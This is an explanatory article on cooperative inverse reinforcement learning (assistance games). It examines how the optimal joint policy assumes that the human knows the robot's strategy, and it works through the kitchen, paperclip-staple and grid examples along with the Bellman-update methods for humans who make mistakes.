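# Assistance games when the human does not know the robot's strategy: the optimal joint policy assumption

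## The game and what its optimal solution assumes about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on a task whose goal only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so the machine gains nothing by working against her, but it has to learn what she wants, mostly from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title, usually shortened to CIRL. Later papers often call it an "assistance game". Researchers call the two players the human and the robot, even when the robot is only software.

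The standard solution is the optimal joint policy, which is a pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the robot, that earns the highest expected reward if both players follow it. An engineer who computes this pair can program the robot to follow its strategy. But the human has probably never seen hers, so she would follow it only if her usual behavior happened to match it.

### A cook and her helper

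*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as its example. A cook wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). Her robot helper does not know which she wants, and she cannot tell it. At each step, the cook and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

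In a slightly different version of the game, the cook moves first and the robot watches before it acts. She starts with bread, which both dishes need. How much the robot can learn from this depends on how she chose. If she works as if she were alone and does not care about the order, she starts with bread half the time when she wants a sandwich (the other option is meat) and a third of the time when she wants soup. A robot that began with even odds should now put the probability of a sandwich at 3/5. Because this only slightly favors the sandwich, the sensible response is to prepare the meat, which both dishes also need, and keep watching.

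The robot could instead assume a rule that Malik and colleagues mention, under which the cook prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. After one slice of bread, a robot that assumes this rule is certain she wants the sandwich. The sandwich still needs bread and meat, and the robot has no reason to prepare one rather than the other. If it prepares bread and the cook actually wanted soup, there is one slice too many for the soup and the reward is lost. If she had started with meat, the robot could not have inferred which dish she wanted, because the rule never prescribes meat for either.

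The robot's arithmetic was fine in both kitchens. What differed was the habit it ascribed to the cook.

### The game

Formally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of world states (in the kitchen, how much of each ingredient stands ready).
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
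- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of the next state, given the current one and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, $\theta$, fixes what the human wants; in the kitchen it is the recipe.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters.
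- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the shared reward and observe each other's actions. Timing varies between papers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human act first within each step, as in the altered kitchen. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a single exchange that the players repeat many times, with a goal that may change from round to round.

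A policy is a player's complete strategy: a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the player can meet. The human's policy $\pi^H$ can depend on $\theta$ and the robot's policy $\pi^R$ cannot. The optimal joint policy is the pair that maximizes

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

This formula includes no separate reward for teaching or learning, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward alone gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

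### How each side reasons about the other

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over $\theta$. After each human action it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta).$$

The second factor is the policy that the robot's designer assumes the human follows. This policy must specify what she would have done if she had other goals, because reaching for bread is evidence that she wants a sandwich only to the extent that someone making soup would have reached for something else. Most of the problems with the optimal joint policy come from this factor.

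A player's best response is the strategy that earns the most given the other player's strategy. In the optimal joint policy, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, because if either player could gain by switching, the pair would not be optimal. However, two strategies can be best responses to each other and still form a mediocre pair.

If the cook ignores the robot, she is part of its environment, and the robot's problem is a POMDP, a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. This description no longer applies once she takes into account what the robot will infer from her choices, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single, larger POMDP still yields the optimal pair of policies.

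Suppose the robot follows a conditional plan, which specifies an action now and a response to each action the cook may take next. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat now. If the cook then prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice; if she prepares tomatoes, it adds another batch; if she prepares meat, it does nothing. The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it and following a given plan afterward. The cook's Q-value for tomatoes therefore includes the batch the robot would add, so she cannot calculate it without knowing the robot's plan.

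Real people do not always take the action with the highest Q-value. The usual model of this is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot Q)$. At $\beta = 0$ she picks uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows her mistakes become rarer.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older alternative to assistance games, the robot infers a reward function by watching a human and assuming that she pursues her goal as if no robot were learning from her. A human who acts this way is called literal, and so is a robot that makes this assumption. A pedagogic human, by contrast, chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a pragmatic robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she does so.

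Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that IRL is the robot's best response to a literal human, but that being literal need not be the human's best response to IRL. In their counterexample, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is $\theta$ per paperclip and $1-\theta$ per staple. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. A literal human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total reward is 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 0.02 less on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. In the optimal pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while a literal human would do so only when $\theta$ is 1/2.

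The human gains those four points only if she knows how the robot will respond, so a newcomer to the factory, who doesn't know this, has no reason to give up the 0.02.

### Four assumptions in one phrase

"Optimal joint policy" sounds like a single idealization. It contains at least four, and a robot's designer can drop some of them while keeping the rest:

1. The human makes no mistakes.
2. She knows the robot's strategy.
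3. Both sides have settled on the same pair of strategies.
4. Both hold the same prior over $\theta$.

People object first to the assumption that the human makes no mistakes. Malik and colleagues call it unrealistic and note that the robot's policy in the optimal pair is optimal only if the human always picks the best action. They instead let her be Boltzmann-rational, but the Q-values that go into her choice still come from the robot's actual plan. She can therefore make mistakes, but she still knows the robot's policy. The opposite case is probably more common, where a careful, competent user is on her first day with the robot and doesn't yet know how it will act.

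Knowing the robot's strategy is a lot to ask even of an expert. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) observes that someone who wants to teach a robot optimally must think about how it learns as well as about the task, and that ordinary near-optimal demonstrations may be easier to give. A person who seems to be failing to teach may therefore be reasonably saving effort.

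A game can have several optimal pairs of strategies, so the human and the robot must also settle on the same pair. In the kitchen where the cook moves first, she could start with bread for a sandwich and meat for soup, or the reverse. Both dishes need both ingredients, so the two codes work equally well. Each code is a convention that links her actions to the robot's interpretation of them. If she uses one code with a robot built for the other, the robot will misread her every time, with full confidence, even if both have analysed the game perfectly. To avoid this, she would have to know which optimal strategy the robot plays, not just that it plays optimally.

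The common prior gets less attention. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2016 paper, one reviewer found it strange that both players should know the distribution over $\theta$ and suggested reading it as the robot's own prior belief. That reading is natural from the robot's side, but the human needs the prior too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on both players knowing it to conclude that either can compute the robot's belief.

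Their block-building example shows what can go wrong when the human does not know the robot's strategy. She and a literal robot are finishing one of two shapes. Her shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block at the side. If the robot's prior probability for her shape was $b$, its new probability is at most $2b/(1+b)$, however rational it assumes she is. With a prior of 0.5, the new probability can reach 2/3, and the robot helps her. With a prior of 0.3, it can reach only about 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong shape. A user who assumes the robot started at even odds cannot foresee this mistake.

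### Ways of not knowing

Users can lack knowledge of the robot's strategy in different ways, and the differences matter for what a designer can do about them.

Some people do not know that the robot learns. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes someone using a coffee-making robot for the first time. She can tell it which drink to make today, or spend five minutes on an interface that records what kinds of coffee she likes. She has no incentive to spend the five minutes unless she considers what a better-informed robot could do for her later. A person like this acts as a literal human, so a designer at least has a definite model of her.

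Some users know that the robot learns from them but not how it interprets their actions. Such a user may try to teach it by exaggerating, repeating herself, or avoiding ambiguous actions, based on how she imagines it learns. If she thinks a literal robot is pragmatic, she will expect it to understand hints that it treats as ordinary behaviour. Her behaviour is harder for the designer to model, because knowing that she is trying to be informative is not enough to predict what she will do.

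The remaining group expects a specific convention, but the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell gives an example from a related game, in which the human is still learning which of several options pays best and the robot sees her choices but not the payoffs. She can report a payoff through her next choice, by staying with an option after a win and switching after a loss, or by doing the opposite. If her choices serve only as messages, the game gives no reason to prefer either code, and a mismatch can leave the team with the lowest possible reward because the robot misreads what she is actively communicating.

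The first two kinds of ignorance violate the assumption that the human knows the robot's strategy. A mistaken convention also violates it, but does so because the human and the robot never settled on the same pair of strategies.

### What the 2016 paper claims for the optimum

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best that human and robot can do if they "can coordinate perfectly" before the human observes $\theta$. They write that computing this pair is not the same as "solving" the game, because a real robot must also "account for coordination problems and strategic uncertainty". They note that the computation treats both actors as programmable, which "may not be feasible in reality", although the computation might help in training people to be better teachers. A footnote leaves the choice among several optimal pairs to future work. One NeurIPS reviewer wanted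 more discussion of this choice and some justification of the solution concept itself.

With those caveats, the optimum has two uses. One is as an upper bound. No human and robot can earn more on average than the optimal pair, which in turn cannot earn more than a team whose robot knows $\theta$ from the start. These inequalities hold for every user, informed or not. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the optimum this way. Their "assistance regret" compares what a human and an assistant earn over many rounds with a fraction, $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent), of what the best fixed pair would have earned on the same goals. They use this fraction because they prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, efficient algorithms cannot in general guarantee more. They also separate the difficulty of computing a good pair from the difficulty of coordinating on it. Over $T$ rounds, their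 guaranteed bound on regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$ if the two sides share a code in advance, and roughly as $T^{3/4}$ if they don't. But the human also follows a prescribed learning algorithm in both cases, so even this result does not cover an untrained user.

The other use is to deploy the robot's half of the joint policy, where the assumption about the human does direct harm. The guarantee covers only the pair, so if the person plays a different strategy, the result may be worse than with a robot designed for that person. The assumption affects the bound only indirectly. The bound remains true, but it may be far above what an uninstructed user could reach with any robot, so a shortfall is not by itself evidence of a bad design.

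Researchers disagree about how much harm to expect. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier work that questioned pragmatic robots because they are sensitive to whether the user means to teach. They reply that these robots respond more readily to a user's cues, even when their model of her is wrong, and so leave her with more control. Hadfield-Menell reports that in a cooking game, a robot built for a pedagogic human also did well with a human who ignored it, because the pedagogic human cared mostly about the dish and used her signals to break ties. The ruined soup example shows that a misreading can happen, but does not show that it is common.

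## Computing the optimal joint policy and what it asks of the user

Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard. The general problem is a Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but make separate observations. Each agent's best action depends on what the others have seen, so each has to track the others' beliefs, including what they believe about its beliefs. The running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. In a CIRL game, though, the only private information is the human's knowledge of $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one planner.

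### The coordinator

The technique comes from control engineering. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed it for systems such as sensor networks and smart grids, where several controllers act on information they only partly share. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers share. The coordinator lacks the private information to choose every action itself, so it gives each controller a table listing an action for each private observation the controller might have made. The controller then takes the action listed for what it observed.

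The paper's smallest example has two controllers. Each sees one public bit and one private bit, then sets a switch to 0 or 1. A controller's strategy assigns a setting to each of the four combinations of bits, so there are 16 strategies per controller and 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator already knows the public bit, so it only needs to assign a setting to each value of the private bit. That leaves 4 possible assignments per controller and 16 pairs. Repeating the search for the other value of the public bit brings the total to 32 comparisons.

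In a CIRL game, the public information is the world state and everything both players have done so far. The robot has no private information, so its table shrinks to a single action, $a^R$. The human's private information is $\theta$, and her table is a decision rule $\delta^H$, which assigns one of her actions to each possible $\theta$. One step of the coordinated game goes like this:

1. The coordinator issues a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot.
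2. The human looks up her own $\theta$ in the rule and takes the action listed there, while the robot takes the action it was given.
3. Both receive the reward, and the world moves to its next state.
4. The coordinator sees what the human did and rules out every $\theta$ for which the rule listed something else.

The last step is Bayes' rule for a human who never departs from her table:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta^H(\theta) = a^H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

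The next world state adds nothing to this, because it depends on the actions and not directly on $\theta$.

The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP, which standard software can solve. Written out for a CIRL game, the value of being in state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = \max_{\delta^H,\, a^R} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\Big[R(s,\delta^H(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,\delta^H(\theta),a^R)\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

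where $b'$ is the belief after the coordinator sees the action $\delta^H(\theta)$. For a game of fixed length, a solver starts at the last step and works backward.

The hidden state of this POMDP is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The kitchen has two recipes and three ingredients, with 0, 1 or 2 units of each ingredient, so it has 27 × 2 = 54 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's private history, which gets longer at every step. That isn't necessary here because the human learns only one private fact, $\theta$, at the start.

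The robot's belief $b$ is also all that either player needs to remember about the past. In any POMDP, a planner loses nothing by acting on its current belief instead of the full history. The coordinator observes the same things as the robot, including the world state $s$, so it is uncertain only about $\theta$ and has the same belief as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on $s$ and $b$, and the human's only on $s$, $b$ and $\theta$.

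This makes the robot simple to build, since it only has to maintain a belief and look up the matching action. But the human's optimal action also depends on $b$, the robot's current belief about her.

### How many rules there are

The price of the reduction is a huge set of actions. A decision rule picks one of $|A^H|$ actions for each of $|\Theta|$ goals, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any robot action:

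$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|.$$

With 4 human actions and 5 possible goals, there are $4^5$ = 1,024 decision rules. If the robot also has 4 actions, the coordinator has 4,096 options at every step, and a sixth goal would raise that to 16,384. In the kitchen, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or nothing, which gives $4^2 \times 4$ = 64 options. (Hadfield-Menell prints 32 for this example in his thesis, which doesn't agree with his own formula.)

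Exact solvers scale badly with the number of recipes and ingredients. Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration, the standard backward method, on kitchens with two ingredients. It took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, although the coordinator's options had only grown from 27 to 81. With four recipes the program ran out of memory on a 16 GB machine, and with a third ingredient it did not finish within two hours. The same paper gives a faster update that avoids listing the rules at all.

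So the reduction is more useful for describing the optimum than for computing it in a real product. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging", but because the robot's belief is sufficient, it justifies approximate methods that track only that belief.

### Where the user comes in

The coordinator is imaginary, so the reduction is valid only if the two players can reproduce its decisions without it. The proof has to work in both directions. A coordinator can imitate any pair of policies by issuing the robot's action and a table of what the human would do for each $\theta$. The players can imitate any coordinator by each running a copy of it. The robot takes the action its copy outputs, and the human looks up the action for her $\theta$ in the table her copy outputs.

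One reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the 2016 paper, thought this proof was either wrong or unclear. The reviewer objected that the robot cannot simulate the coordinator, because the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human. Mathematically, the robot can do this because the rule depends only on public information. It can compute the rule without being able to carry it out, and it needs the rule anyway to update its belief. The more doubtful assumption is that the human also simulates the coordinator.

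Nayyar and colleagues describe their controllers as passive because they receive their tables and "simply use them". This works for a smart grid, where an engineer programs every controller. In an assistance game, one controller is a person, and she receives no table. To act as the solution requires, she would have to know the coordinator's whole policy, start from the robot's prior, and track how the robot's belief changes after every action, because her table can change whenever that belief does. She could then look up the action for her goal.

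In the equation for $V$, the solver maximizes over both $\delta^H$ and the robot's action, so it chooses the human's behavior as well as the robot's to make the pair do as well as possible. It is easy to miss how strong this assumption is because $\delta^H$ looks like a description of how the human behaves.

The optimal joint policy can require odd behavior from the user. In the kitchen solution that Malik and colleagues describe, the robot starts by preparing meat. A cook who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a cook who wants a sandwich does nothing. If she were working alone, doing nothing would waste a turn. Here the robot infers from it that she isn't making soup, and they make the right dish every time. A real cook who wants a sandwich would probably get the bread instead of waiting.

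If the human chooses bread, which the rule lists for neither dish, the update sets the probability of both dishes to zero and the belief is undefined. The solution need not cover this case, because in the solver's model the human never chooses bread. An engineer who installs the robot's half of the solution has to decide separately how the robot should respond to actions outside the rule, which may be common with a new user.

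An action that the rule lists for a different goal can be worse than one it doesn't list at all. The human uses only the row of her table for her own goal, but the robot's inference depends on every row. So she has to choose an action that is sensible for her goal and that the solution hasn't reserved for another goal, which she can't check without seeing the other rows.

### Paperclips and staples

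The paperclip and staple game from the 2016 paper is small enough to solve by hand, and it shows how much the user's knowledge of the robot's strategy matters when nothing else changes. The human chooses among (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0), and the robot among (0,90), (50,50) and (90,0), where $(p,q)$ means $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

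The robot moves last, so it will learn nothing more about $\theta$. Since the reward is linear in $\theta$, the robot should act as if $\theta$ were equal to the mean of its belief. In an example from the paper, the robot expects two staples from the human whenever $\theta$ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, its belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3, and it acts as if $\theta$ were 1/6. In general, if the mean is $m$, 90 staples earn $90(1-m)$, a mixed batch earns 50, and 90 paperclips earn $90m$. The robot should make staples if $m$ is below 4/9, paperclips if $m$ is above 5/9, and a mixed batch in between.

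The human's decision rules can't all be listed, because $\theta$ is continuous. Even if $\theta$ could take only the 11 values 0, 0.1, ..., 1, there would be $3^{11}$ = 177,147 rules. But the robot has only 27 strategies, because it can observe three human actions and has three responses to each. For each strategy, the human's best rule follows directly. The best of the 27 is the natural one, where the robot makes more of whatever the human made.

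Against that robot, the human is really choosing between three totals: $92(1-\theta)$ if she makes two staples, 51 if she makes one of each, and $92\theta$ if she makes two paperclips. She should switch from staples to one of each where

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446,$$

and from one of each to paperclips where $92\theta = 51$, at $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$. A literal human switches at 1/2.

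| Human makes | Literal human does so if | Optimal pair does so if | Robot's reply | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | θ < 1/2 | θ < 41/92 | (0,90) | 92(1−θ) |
| (1,1) | θ = 1/2 | 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92 | (50,50) | 51 |
| (2,0) | θ > 1/2 | θ > 51/92 | (90,0) | 92θ |

The robot's column is the same for both humans. If the human is literal, the mean of $\theta$ is 0.25 after two staples, 0.5 after one of each and 0.75 after two paperclips. If she follows the optimal rule, the means are about 0.22, 0.5 and 0.78. In each case, the two means fall on the same side of 4/9 and of 5/9, so the same program is the best response to both humans, and any difference in reward comes from what the human does.

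The paper gives the thresholds. The averages below are arithmetic from its payoffs and do not appear in it. For the optimal pair, the expected total is

$$2\int_0^{41/92} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta + 51\cdot\tfrac{10}{92} \approx 69.27,$$

and for a literal human with the same robot it is

$$2\int_0^{1/2} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 69.00.$$

The difference is 25/92, or about 0.27, which is 0.4 percent of the total. This small loss falls entirely on the 11 percent of cases where the user is nearly indifferent between the two products. In those cases it averages 2.5 and approaches 5 as $\theta$ gets close to 1/2. Users with $\theta$ outside this middle range lose nothing, because the literal action is already optimal for them.

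The 0.27 is small compared with the difference between two other robots, again calculated from the paper's payoffs. A robot that could not see what the human made would always produce a mixed batch, and the team would average 51.5. With a robot that knew $\theta$ from the start, the average would be 69.28. So a literal human, who isn't trying to tell the robot anything, already supplies nearly all of the useful information, and teaching supplies almost all of the little that remains. The game was built to prove that a gap can exist, so it isn't evidence of whether the assumption about the user generally makes a large or small difference to the team's reward.

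A designer cannot close this gap by changing the robot. The robot is already the best possible one for a literal human, so 69.00 is the most she can get with any robot. She can get the remaining 0.27 only if she learns how the robot will respond to one of each.

Even then, it depends on a part of the program that a literal human never uses, the robot's reply to (1,1). She makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero, so a robot built for her could reply in any way without lowering the expected payoff. If the programmer had chosen "make 90 staples" as that reply, every test with literal users would have given the same average payoff. But a user who later studied the robot would find that she had nothing to gain from making one of each.

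### An assumption that experience undermines

In their Theorem 3, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put in formal terms the point that being literal need not be the human's best response. The theorem concerns apprenticeship games, in which the robot learns during a first phase and acts alone during a second. Write $\pi^E$ for the literal human's policy and $\text{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to $\pi$. Then there are apprenticeship games in which

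$$\text{br}(\text{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

The paperclip game is one example, which is enough to prove that such games exist. The theorem does not establish how common they are or how much the human gains.

Assuming a literal human is therefore not a safe default either. The assumption may describe a new user well, but as she comes to understand the robot, she has a reason to stop behaving that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this from experienced users, whose demonstrations will be better for teaching than for earning immediate reward.

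In the paperclip game the change does no harm. Once the user has learned to teach, a robot that still assumes she is literal puts the mean of $\theta$ after two staples at 0.25 instead of the correct 0.22. It makes 90 staples either way, because it does so for any mean below 4/9. With a finer choice of batches, the same error could lead it to make the wrong batch.

The theorem also suggests looking for good pairs by fixing one player's strategy, computing the other's best response, and alternating until nothing changes. This takes little computation. In this game, if the search starts with a literal human, the robot's first best response is final, the human's strategy changes once, and the result is the optimal pair. Nayyar and colleagues warn that the method is not reliable in general, because it stops at any pair in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Even in this game, it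 settles on a worse pair if it starts with a robot that uses the reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples".

### Simulated teachers

In a larger experiment in the 2016 paper, a robot learns to navigate a grid. For the first half of the time steps, the human steers the robot while it learns from the path she takes. The robot then starts again from a random square and drives itself. The reward for a square depends on its distance from each of several landmarks. Both players know where the landmarks are, and $\theta$ represents how much the human likes or dislikes each one.

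The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is trying to earn reward but makes some mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues paired it with two simulated humans. The expert, who is literal, steers so as to collect the most reward. The instructive human chooses the path $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

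Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up how close the path stays to each landmark, so the first term is the reward she collects on the way. $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone whose reward parameter is $\theta$. The second term therefore penalizes paths that would mislead the robot, and $\eta$ sets the weight of that penalty. This only approximates her best response, since computing the exact one would take too long.

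In the illustrated example, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond the location of the maximum. The instructive human visits both areas.

They ran both humans on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with 3 landmarks and with 10. The main measure was regret: how much reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. They also measured the distance between the estimated and true parameters, and the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the paths that each would lead to. The instructive human did better on all three. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the numbers, and lower is better throughout:

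| Measure | Expert, 3 landmarks | Instructive, 3 landmarks | Expert, 10 landmarks | Instructive, 10 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Parameter distance | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 landmarks, teaching removes about 98 percent of the regret. With 10, it removes about 73 percent, even though it hardly brings the estimated parameters closer to the true ones. The robot can apparently get much better at the task without estimating much more precisely what the human wants, which is a reason to judge such systems by the reward they earn rather than the accuracy of their estimates.

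As in the paperclip game, the robot runs the same algorithm with both humans, so the improvement comes only from the human's behavior. These gains look much larger than 0.4 percent because they are reductions in regret, the shortfall from a robot that knows $\theta$. By the same measure, teaching removes about 98 percent of the regret in the paperclip game. The grid experiment measures regret only for the robot's driving and leaves out whatever reward the human gave up while demonstrating, so the reduction in regret overstates her net benefit by an unknown amount.

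The larger caveat is that the instructive human is given the robot's algorithm. She can compute $\phi_\theta$ only because she knows what the robot expects to see, and the experimenters tuned $\eta$ for her by cross-validation before the game began. The experiment measures how much this knowledge helps someone who uses it well. No real person took part, and the experiment does not show whether a user could work out the same path by watching the robot.

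A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumes the human to be, and the instructive human had the lowest regret at an intermediate setting. If the robot assumes that she acts at random, it learns nothing from her. If it assumes that she is perfectly optimal, many values of $\theta$ predict the same path, so she cannot show it which one is hers. A designer could therefore make a robot easier to teach by having it expect some mistakes, even from a user who makes none. But the teacher in this experiment knew the algorithm, and the best setting could be different for someone who doesn't.

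## Planning for humans who make mistakes: the generalized Bellman update

The coordinator in the last section fills every row of the human's table with the best available action, so the robot's half of the solution suits a human who never makes mistakes. Two papers from overlapping teams at Berkeley show how to plan for a human who sometimes does. Both change the Bellman update, the step in a planning algorithm that computes the value of the current situation from the values of those that can follow it. The equation for $V$ in the last section is an example. In both papers, the human still knows how the robot will respond to her.

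### A belief update that allows for mistakes

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the human see the robot's move $a^R$ before she commits to her own. They argue that people can usually predict a robot's action once they have seen it begin. She then chooses as a Boltzmann-rational human:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big).$$

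In the test problems, the reward is 1 for the right dish and 0 otherwise. So at $\beta = 5$, the human is about 148 times as likely to choose an action that secures the dish as one that ruins it. At $\beta = 1$, she is less than 3 times as likely.

The robot uses the same probabilities to interpret what she did:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

Modeling the human as Boltzmann-rational fixes one defect of the coordinator's solution, in which the robot's belief is undefined after an action that the table doesn't list for any goal. A Boltzmann-rational human takes every action with nonzero probability, so the robot can update its belief even after an unexpected slice of bread.

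The robot itself makes no mistakes. It picks the action with the highest expected Q-value, averaged over its belief and over her possible choices:

$$\pi_R(s,b) = \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{a^H,\theta} Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

The Q-values come from the reward now plus the discounted value of the next step:

$$Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\Big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma\,W(s',b';\theta)\Big].$$

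Here $W$ is the average Q-value at the next step, where both players follow these same rules.

These equations are circular. The value of preparing bread depends on what the robot will believe after seeing bread. That belief depends on how likely she was to prepare bread for each recipe, which depends on the value of preparing bread. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a set of Q-values and a way of interpreting her actions that each follow from the other.

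The paperclip and staple game is a convenient place to check one. Suppose the robot makes more of whatever the human made, and let $\beta = 0.5$. Those replies determine her Q-values for every $\theta$, and the Q-values determine how often she makes each batch. Bayes' rule then puts the robot's mean for $\theta$ at about 0.22 after two staples, 0.5 after one of each and 0.78 after two paperclips. Given those means, the robot's best replies are the ones the calculation started from, so the loop closes. (This is arithmetic from the game's payoffs, and Fisac and colleagues use a different example.)

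In longer games the solver works backward from the last step. When it reaches a given step, it already has the later Q-values, so it only has to find the fixed point for that step. Fisac and colleagues took the idea from a cognitive model of teaching, in which a teacher picks examples that raise a learner's belief in the right answer. But the human in their game wants the dish, and teaches the robot only as far as a better-informed robot helps her get it. They also warn that there may be more than one fixed point.

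In their test kitchen, ChefWorld, the ingredients are spinach, tomatoes and bread, and only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and together they finish the soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions does not infer that she wants soup.

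With four recipes and a robot that starts with even odds, the teams cooked the right dish this often:

| Team | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The second team at $\beta = 5$ does better than the first team does when its human makes no mistakes. But both the human and the robot differ between the two rows. The human in the second row knows how the robot will interpret her, whereas the human in the first ignores the robot's inferences. The table therefore doesn't show how much a pragmatic robot would help a user who doesn't know how it will interpret her.

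### One maximization per goal

Fisac and colleagues solved the soup and salad example on a grid of possible beliefs. Malik and colleagues object that this approach does not guarantee an optimal answer and does not scale. Their own method starts from the robot's conditional plans, so the solver doesn't have to update a belief while it evaluates a plan.

A plan is a pair $\sigma = (a^R, v)$, where $a^R$ is the robot's action now and $v(a^H)$ is the plan the robot will follow next if the human does $a^H$. Each plan has an α-vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each combination of world state and goal. The entry $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ is the expected total reward from following $\sigma$ when the state is $s$ and the human's goal is $\theta$. The solver computes a plan's value at a belief $b$ by averaging these entries, weighted by the probabilities in $b$.

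Once the robot's replies are written down, the human's Q-values follow directly:

$$Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

Now suppose a coordinator wants the best decision rule $\delta^H$ to go with this plan. The entry for a given goal appears only in that goal's own term of the sum, so the coordinator can choose each entry separately:

$$\max_{\delta^H}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_H(s,\theta,\delta^H(\theta),\sigma) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H} Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma).$$

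With four human actions and five goals, the left side compares 1,024 rules. The right side needs only 20 Q-values.

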